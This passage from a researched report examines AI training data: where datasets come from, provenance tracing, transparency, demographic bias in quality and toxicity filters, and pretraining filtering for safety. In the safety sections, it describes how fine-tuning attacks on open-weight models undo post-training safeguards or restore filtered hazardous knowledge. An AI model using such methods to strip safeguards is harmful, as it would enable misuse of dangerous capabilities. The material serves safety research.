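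Organisations in North America and Europe made the datasets that hold 93% of the text tokens, 61% of the speech hours and 60% of the video hours. African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2% of each. The audit measured concentration across countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all have equal shares and close to 1 when one has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, with no significant change since 2013. The number of languages had grown to more than 600, but most new datasets still contained only one.

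These shares are based on where the organisation that released each dataset has its headquarters. If a European university released a speech dataset made entirely from Kenyan videos, the audit would count it as European. The figures are therefore good evidence of who decides what goes into datasets, but weaker evidence of whose speech and writing the datasets contain.

### Fingerprints and signatures

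Audits like these require a lot of reading, whereas a computer can compare hashes almost instantly. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and the slightest change to the file produces a different string. If the clinic's page recommends holding a burn under cool running water for 20 minutes and someone later changes the 20 to a 2, anyone who has the original hash can detect the change. But if the clinic itself mistyped the number, exact copies of the page will still match the original hash. Matching hashes show only that two copies are the same, not that the advice is right, that the clinic consented, or that the dataset has enough pages from clinics like it.

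People can record a dataset's history by linking hashes. Everyone who processes the data records the hash of what they received, what they did to it and the hash of the result, then adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key could produce. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* uses an existing web standard to record the steps in such a history, which can cover individual records. A reader can use the signatures to check who vouched for each step, but not whether the step was described accurately.

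Where nobody kept a history, researchers can sometimes rebuild one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, did so for datasets used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the results. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Inspect 30 to 50 items from each dataset by hand, and put all the questions into a common format.
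2. Hash every question, then go through the datasets in order of release and note each appearance.
3. For questions with no exact match, use software to find others with a similar meaning, and have people judge whether they match.
4. If more than 1% of the questions still have no known source, look for missing datasets and repeat.

Researchers traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million items to 20 original sources. Most of the datasets were variants of the same few sources, so a developer who combines several may add many items but little variety, and may import the same errors several times. The researchers also found 36,148 items that closely matched questions in mathematics tests for AI models. A model trained on those items could score well partly because its training data included the test questions or close matches to them.

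The count of leaked questions is probably too low, because it includes only matches with a similarity of at least 90%. The researchers saw many more leaked questions at around 80%, particularly rewritten multiple-choice questions. The method also finds the earliest copy among the datasets the researchers collected, which may not be the original. They used SHA-1 hashes, which are fine for finding ordinary duplicates but not for protecting against attackers, since cryptographers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

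### From an answer back to the training text

If a chatbot recommends putting butter on a burn, its developer will want to know where the advice came from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. They applied it to an earlier generation of the Olmo models, whose training data held about 4.6 trillion tokens.

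The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. If the whole phrase is absent, the longest partial match is next to where the phrase would have been, so the tool needs only one lookup for each starting point in the answer. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds.

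A match shows that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show the words caused the answer. The model may have learned about butter from thousands of pages that phrase the advice differently. The tool can also miss a source when the text has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with changed names. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

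A causal claim requires an estimate of how the model would have behaved with different data. Retraining it without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers developed influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training example z slightly more weight:

change in loss on the answer ≈ −ε ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ε is the extra weight, and each ∇L lists how the loss on its text changes with each model parameter. If training on either text would move the parameters in the same direction, the result is usually negative, meaning that more weight on z makes the answer more likely. The matrix H records the curvature of the loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 32 billion parameters it is too large to write out in full. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions effective on a small scale but too computationally demanding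 for trillions of tokens.

Huang and colleagues instead measured the effect of whole sources. They trained a separate copy of one base model on each source, then gave the base model and the copy the same questions from that source. If only the copy answered a question correctly, they classed the question as learnable. This method tests the effect by experiment rather than approximating it, but the copy had been trained on those questions, so some of its success may come from memorization. The method also doesn't measure what a source contributes when mixed with others.

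### Proving which data a model learned from

All these methods assume access to the training data, but an outsider without it might still want proof that a company used the data it named. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that the developer has to commit to the data in advance, because it is very hard to tell afterwards whether a model learned from a particular record.

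In one system, the developer hashes every item, then hashes the hashes in groups until one string remains, and publishes that string. Any later change to an item would change the string. The developer also generates a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify a calculation without seeing the private data in it. The proof links a public starting model, the hashed dataset and a declared training procedure to the released model.

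Generating the proof took 17 to 31 seconds per training step, so 1,000 steps run one after another would take roughly five to nine hours. Checking the finished proof took less than a fifth of a second. However, the tests used a form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters, and pretraining a large model requires far more computation.

The system can also enforce quotas. For example, a developer could prove that 20% of the examples in each pass through the data were labeled "Hausa". The proof would not show that the text was in Hausa, that a person wrote it or that its author agreed to its use. It also would not cover what the starting model learned earlier, from data that its own developer may never have disclosed.

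### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, partly because 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter. Some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

Training data was among the most secretive areas. These are the scores for some of the companies:

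| Company | How it acquired its data | What the data contains, and who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

AI21 Labs disclosed a great deal about how it acquired its data but scored no points on the mix of languages or subjects in it. Five companies disclosed how much data they had used, and for three of them that was the only point in the last column. So at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed the mix of languages. For the other companies' models, outsiders lacked adequate public figures to judge whether the data represented any particular group of people.

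The index covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer ones have since replaced. Mozilla's more recent *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Olmo is a fuller release, and Mozilla describes another, a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code.

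Documentation of individual datasets has gaps too. Longpre and colleagues found neither a licence nor a statement of intended use for 19% of text datasets, 14% of speech datasets and 36% of video datasets.

California and the European Union now require some developers to publish summaries of their training data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that these summaries still do not reveal the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset. For example, a summary of the Olmo corpus could accurately state that most of it comes from web pages without mentioning which kinds of writing the quality classifier scored highly.

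### Does documentation reduce bias?

Hohensinner and colleagues suggest that provenance research could enable a developer who notices biased output to trace the bias to part of the training data, label that part and train the next version differently. The audits, the ratings of Croissant records and the transparency index don't test this idea, because none of them compared the errors of models built with and without good records.

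Huang and colleagues measured a benefit from tracing data, though not one related to bias. They removed the leaked test questions from a dataset called DAPO and replaced them with learnable questions from Stack Exchange, which few later datasets had used. The new version produced the best overall mathematics results of the six datasets they compared, at both model sizes. Tracing the sources made the change possible, but choosing learnable questions may account for much of the gain.

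A good record may also not help if readers miss what it implies. A datasheet that described the label as "annual cost" would have been accurate for the software that underestimated Black patients' needs, but a reader would still have had to realise that cost was the wrong target.

Few courses seem to teach students how to check where data came from. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 university programmes. Of these, 29 advertised some coverage of ethics, but only eight advertised teaching on how health data comes about or how its flaws limit a model. Others may teach this without advertising it. Researchers could test documentation directly by giving several teams the same flawed dataset, providing a datasheet to only half of them, and comparing their models' errors on each group of people in the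 data.

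## Who is removed when data are filtered for quality and harm?

A datasheet usually describes what is in a dataset but not what its developers discarded. For web text, the discarded part is often much larger than the part kept, as it was for Olmo. Developers filter mainly with word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. These methods make different errors, so they remove text by and about different people.

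### How the filters work

A word list removes every page or sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the word means there. Because a single match can remove a whole page, long pages are more likely to be removed than short ones. Suppose one harmless sentence in 500 contains a listed word, as a sentence about sex education might. A ten-sentence page then has a 2% chance of removal, and a 200-sentence page has a 33% chance.

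A toxicity classifier is a model trained on texts that people have labelled as toxic or acceptable. It gives each new text a probability of being toxic, and the developer removes everything above a threshold, such as 0.8. It can partly account for context, but it also learns the labellers' habits.

A quality classifier does not look for harm at all. The developer picks a set of reference texts that seem good, takes a random sample of web pages, and trains a model to tell the two apart. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 with Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. If the two sets are equal in size, an ideal classifier gives page x the score

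s(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + W(x))

where R(x) is how common such pages are in the reference set and W(x) is how common they are in the web sample. If a style of writing makes up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.4% of the web, its score is 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. Nothing in the formula measures whether the page is true or useful.

The classifier can also pick up accidental differences between the two sets. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as the reference set. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than ordinary web pages, so the classifier gave short texts higher scores. The same study found that quality filtering works because it discards bad text, not because the surviving text resembles the reference set. A page unlike Wikipedia may therefore be good training data.

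Outsiders can rarely check who is filtered out of the training data for commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that developers now tend not to release their filtering scripts or the results. Most of the evidence comes from open corpora and from researchers who rebuild the filters.

### C4 and its word list

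The best-studied example of a filtered corpus is C4, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and used to train the T5 model. They dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. They also dropped every page containing a word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

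Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the word list. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the ones that stayed, as one would expect if a single match removes a whole page.

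The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. These included discussions of same-sex marriage.

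Software estimated which variety of English each document was in. The list removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. The removal rate for African American English was 6.8 times the White-aligned rate.

These dialect figures are less reliable than they look. The software that identified the dialect was trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read texts from C4 that the software had labelled as the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the software gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Part of the 42% therefore reflects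 the word list's removal of such spam, and the rate for people's own writing could be higher or lower.

Even so, the list probably does affect how the dialect is represented in the corpus. Deas and colleagues searched the corpus for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all of them became less frequent after filtering. Their order of frequency also changed, so the list altered which forms of the dialect would be most common in a model's training data.

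### Dialect and toxicity labels

A classifier could in principle avoid the crude errors of a word list, but it learns from labelled examples, and the labels can be biased in the same way. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse. In one set of about 25,000 tweets, the label "offensive" had a correlation of 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English. In another set of about 100,000, the correlation for "abusive" was 0.36. Models trained on such labels were twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in every classifier.

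The classifiers may be responding to swearing rather than dialect, which is difficult to rule out with tweets. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, looked at a popular dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard English. The translators made the tweets more formal and often cut the swear words, so more than a tenth of the originals contained more swearing than their translations. A test that uses those pairs would not separate the effect of dialect from the effects of profanity and formality.

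In an experiment, Sap and colleagues reminded some labellers of the dialect a tweet was probably written in, or of its author's likely race. These labellers were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The wording of the tweets was the same, so some of the original labels must have reflected how people read the dialect. This suggests that swearing is not the full explanation.

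Filtering is one plausible reason chatbots serve speakers of such dialects less well. Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave lower-quality answers to questions in several minority dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap. But they could test only the finished product, so they couldn't separate the effect of filtering from that of the dialects' scarcity on the web.

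### Whose writing counts as good?

Quality classifiers raise a different problem because the developer chooses the reference texts. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on articles from American high school newspapers, matched to each school's ZIP code. School newspapers suit this test because they are the same kind of publication written by people in different circumstances. The researchers expected newspapers from wealthier areas to resemble the formal, professional texts in the reference set, and the filter did tend to score them higher, although it was not designed to measure income.

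Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers, on web texts that their software had classed as African American English or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia, which contains little African American English, as part of their reference set. Errors in the dialect software also make the result less certain. The researchers used only texts to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the native speakers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of such texts.

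A second test avoided that problem by using texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of real conversations in African American English, the most natural examples, than to tweets or hip hop lyrics. But few such transcripts exist online for a filter to accept. Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may affect the dialect's presence in a corpus more than filtering does.

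The strictness of the filter still seems to matter. The software classed 0.18% of documents as African American English in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, but only 0.0009%, about 1/200 of that share, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. However, an educational corpus would contain less everyday speech of any kind, so this comparison does not isolate bias against one dialect.

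### Women, men and seven filters

The studies so far concern the way people write. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at whom the text is about. They took five samples of English pages from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents, and used a database of 10.8 million people to find the named individuals and look up their gender and origin. An average sample mentioned Western men 85,276 times, Western women 22,185 times, post-colonial men 15,272 times and post-colonial women 5,292 times. ("Post-colonial" is the researchers' term, and it includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.)

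They then applied seven filters. The first, the Shutterstock list, was used for C4 and most often matched sexual words. The second, Hatebase, is a list of hate speech terms. The next three are toxicity classifiers, and the last two are quality classifiers with different reference texts. The first four columns of figures show the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women | Removal ratio, Western women to men | Change in Western women per Western man |
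|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% | 1.8 | −1.9% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3 | −0.1% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 1.2 | 0.0% |
| FastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 3.0 | −0.6% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% | 4.2 | −0.7% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% | 0.8 | +2.8% |
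| Quality, web text | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 0.7 | +21% |

The removal ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's. The Shutterstock list has a ratio of 1.8 (4.2 / 2.3), so it was nearly twice as likely to remove a mention of a Western woman as a mention of a Western man. The web-text quality filter has a ratio of 0.7 (33.1 / 44.6), so it was more likely to remove a mention of a Western man.

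The last column shows how much each filter changes the number of women mentioned per man. After the Shutterstock list, 95.8% of the mentions of Western women and 97.7% of the mentions of Western men remain, so the number falls by 1.9% (0.958 / 0.977 = 0.981). After the web-text filter, it rises by 21% (0.669 / 0.554 = 1.21). A high removal ratio is a good sign that a filter treats groups differently, but a poor measure of how much the corpus changes. The largest ratio in the table, 4.2 for profanity-check, goes with a change of less than 1% because that filter removes so little.

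Stranisci and Hardmeier say in their introduction that filtering affects women most, and in their conclusion they describe a systematic negative effect on women. This is a fair summary of the results for the word lists and, with one tie, for the toxicity classifiers. However, the two quality filters affected men most, and they removed far more text than the other five filters. The researchers report this but set it aside, arguing that quality filters are poor at detecting harm and so the loss of men is not a side effect of removing harmful text. That is a reasonable point about the cause, but a model trained on the filtered corpus would still be trained on the changed proportions.

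Quality is a poor stand-in for safety. Both quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. The web-text filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged, and the Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the flagged ones. The harm filters also disagreed with one another, with profanity-check flagging only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

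Some of the smaller differences in the table may mean nothing. For example, Perspective's 0.11% for post-colonial women is about six mentions in an average sample. The method also finds only people notable enough to be in the database, which holds more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners. The method can't show what happens to text about ordinary people or to text by women.

### When is a removal a mistake?

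Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that was not one of the most common occupations among the women in the samples. Some of the gap between women and men therefore comes from pages that many developers would want to remove. Other matches look like errors, such as "married to", which was one of the five most common matches for the Hatebase list.

Removal ratios don't show whether a filter removes more pages about one group because more of them are abusive or because it makes more mistakes about that group. For example, a filter might screen 1,000 pages about each of two groups, where 200 pages about the first group and 50 about the second are abusive. If it removes every abusive page and wrongly removes 2% of the harmless pages about each group, it takes out 216 pages about the first group and 69 about the second. The ratio is 3.1, even though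 the filter's error rate on harmless pages is the same for both groups. To find out whether a filter makes more mistakes about one group, someone has to read the pages it flagged.

An audit from June 2026 tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Guardrails are classifiers that check a chatbot's questions and answers while people are using it.

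| System | Used as | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| Hatebase list | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.9 |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
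| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |

The audit concludes that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. For transgender people, its figures support this for the three guardrails and one filter. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often, probably because the slurs it lists target other groups. The pattern was similar for women. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men, while the other three filters flagged both at nearly the same rate.

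In this audit, the Shutterstock list flagged about half of even the cisgender mentions, whereas it removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples. The audit's sentences evidently contain much more sexual material than ordinary web pages do, so its percentages don't measure how often filters remove text about these groups from a typical corpus.

This matters most for the audit's most extreme result. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Hatebase flagged 0.2%. A rate of 0.2% requires at least 400 sentences. But a few hundred sentences can come from a few pages, and repetitive text, such as advertisements on a single escort site, would be likely to produce such uniform results. If the sentences came from such a site, the result reflects that site's text rather than text about Central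 Americans in general.

Two annotators read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. They wanted to keep 76 because the sentences gave practical information, including one on how doctors examine warts, and 54 because the sentences expressed a political view. The systems also missed explicit hate speech and private information that the annotators would have removed.

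The 88.5% is probably too high as an estimate of how often filters are wrong. The auditors oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be borderline cases. The two annotators were interns, and their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They judged single sentences, whereas a developer might remove a page because of the surrounding text. Like the previous study, the audit measured who was mentioned rather than who was writing, so removing a hostile page about transgender people counts as removing a transgender mention even though it doesn't exclude a transgender author.

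### Filtering images by their captions

Models that connect images with words learn from captioned pictures, and developers commonly keep only those with English captions. This filter selects by the language of the caption, regardless of what the pictures show. If a family in Kano posts a photograph of its stove with a Hausa caption, the photograph is removed, and the model learns about stoves only from places where people write in English.

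Pouget and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, found that filtering training data to English only made vision-language models worse at recognising images from poorer households and at tasks that depend on knowledge of different cultures. The usual tests did not reveal this loss because they use mostly Western images, and models trained on English-only data could even score better on them.

In the same study, training a model first on unfiltered data from around the world and then on English image-caption pairs improved its cultural knowledge without lowering its scores on the usual tests. English captions may help teach a model to follow English, but developers can use them without discarding images that have captions in other languages.

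Newer work on image data also gives some support for filtering less. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public datasets into 24 million examples for models that answer questions about images. They had other models rate every question and answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as relevance and formatting. Mathematics got lower ratings on all four, so a strict cutoff would have removed a lot of it. They found that keeping a broad range of examples worked better than aggressive filtering. However, they measured the breadth of tasks and images, not how well the models served different groups of people.

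### The case for filtering

Developers still have good reason to filter the raw web, because much of it is spam, broken text and repetition. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic corpus, accepts that its filtering rules discard a little useful text but argues that the net effect is "strongly positive" because they remove far more noise. Removing abusive text can also protect the people it is about. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list lowered the share of African American texts that their readers considered stereotyping or inappropriate for a model to imitate. The readers still judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to be stereotyping, although they hardly agreed on which ones. These findings do not establish whether such filtering makes a model behave more safely.

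Like average loss, the net-benefit argument can hide harm to a small group. Before the word list was applied, about 0.11% of C4's documents were classed as African American English. Removing 42% of them shrinks the corpus by less than one document in 2,000.

### Attempts at fairer filters

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web corpora. Developers who keep a filter can try to correct it in several places, including the labels and the reference set. The experiment with reminders about dialect shows that better instructions change what people label offensive. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes retraining a classifier without the shortest reference texts, to stop it from using length as a sign of quality. Developers could make a similar correction for dialect by adding good texts in the dialects that the filter tends to reject, if such texts exist.

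Testing filters is easier but still uncommon. Stranisci and Hardmeier single out Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers checked their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English before using it. This check requires samples whose dialect is known from their source, since software that guesses the dialect can misclassify a list of rappers as African American speech.

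A developer can also change who chooses the text. For ROOTS, the corpus used to train the multilingual model BLOOM, the organisers held events where language communities listed websites worth collecting. People who know a language can recognise good sites that automatic scoring would exclude, but they can cover only a small part of the web.

Finally, a filter can attach a score to a page instead of deleting it. RedPajama-v2 provides more than 20 billion documents with ready-made quality measures for each, so users can choose their own thresholds. Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later in development. If a threshold turns out to remove 40% of one group's harmless writing, a developer who has kept the pages can change the threshold and recover that writing.

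## Does removing harmful text make a model safer?

Developers accept the losses that filters cause partly because they expect a safer model. Whether they get one depends on what they want to prevent. Removing text has worked best for keeping particular knowledge out of a model, such as how to make a virus more contagious. It also makes abusive output, such as slurs and threats, less common, but it can leave the model worse at recognising abuse. If the goal is for a model to behave well when it acts on its own, for instance by not blackmailing anyone, there is better evidence for adding good examples than for removing bad ones.

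### Dangerous knowledge

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without biology text that could help someone build a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The filter began with a list of terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which accounted for 91.6% of the pretraining documents. A classifier could then examine the rest and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

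The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main corpus, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of one version, where it reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5%.

On the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, a model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore also had the models rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

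Filtering had a clearer advantage over other safeguards when the researchers attacked the models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which usually defeats safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of risky biology text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid another safeguard but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

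Ten thousand steps is still not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so anyone who can run it could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, since the documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can also use knowledge it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes harmful subjects internally, prevented this. But none of the defences withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. Filtering therefore gives less protection when a model can search the web, at least for facts that a search would find.

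Anthropic got a smaller effect when it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that a medium-sized model's score on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The calculation is fair, but a model that scored so close to chance had little weapons knowledge to lose. Scores on other subjects did not fall significantly. The team left for future work the question of whether the filtered model resists retraining.

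In the same project, a filter did well in testing but failed in use. The classifier that best separated harmful from harmless documents was a large model following written instructions, but versions of the same model had written the test documents. When the team added it as a second check on the real corpus, the trained model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than it would have with no filtering. The team suspects that the test documents were not representative enough of real ones.

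### Removing words instead of pages

Both of these teams removed whole documents, but Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small for a test of weapons knowledge to be informative. Their filter would have targeted the Nigerian clinic's page on burns. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, whereas a token filter could hide the instructions for treating a burn and keep the clinic's address and opening hours.

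The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods were more effective in larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They scored slightly lower in biology, but not in subjects further from medicine.

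Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. An attacker needed about 13 times as much medical text to restore the abilities of the largest token-filtered model as to restore those of the unlearned model.

A model can still learn to refuse medical questions after medical text is filtered out of its training data. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse such questions and answer ordinary ones, the best token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. They think the token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has learned from words it has not. In support of this, they found that filtered models could distinguish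 medicine from other subjects but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

The classifier behind these results disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding random errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. This removes nearly all the dangerous text and a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains.

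That remedy depends on some relevant text surviving the filter. A model can probably relearn general biology from thousands of remaining English pages, but in a corpus with only 600,000 tokens of Javanese, an aggressive filter could remove most of the health advice in that language. The tests for side effects in these three studies cover areas such as academic subjects, everyday reasoning and code, so they would not reveal such a loss.

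### The Kimi example

Hacking is harder to filter out than facts about biological viruses, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to do so for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

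In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The targets include the Linux kernel. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered version that was released solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered version is still far better at hacking than the previous model, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

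The timing of the filtering may be part of the explanation. Maier reports that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as K3 and removed the material from two later stages of training, so the base model could have learned about hacking before the filtering began. Moonshot also kept general coding tasks in the data. Anthropic warns that some abilities with both good and harmful uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them cleanly.

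Moonshot's comparison of the two versions is useful because other developers have published so little. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found several such statements from leading developers in 2025, but none specified precisely what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

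### Toxic text

Filtering out abusive text makes a model less abusive. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) trained models on versions of the Pile, an open corpus, after toxicity filters had removed different amounts of text. One filter, which removed about 9% of the data, lowered three measures of toxic or biased output by an average of 18%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy at identifying toxic text by an average of 1% across four tests. The loss was small compared with the gain, but it matters more if the developer wants to use the model to moderate content.

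Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of adding toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an early Olmo model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, the corpus Google had filtered with its word list. They then varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the total. As the share of 4chan text grew, the models produced more toxic text but also became better at detecting it.

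The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that a model computes. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

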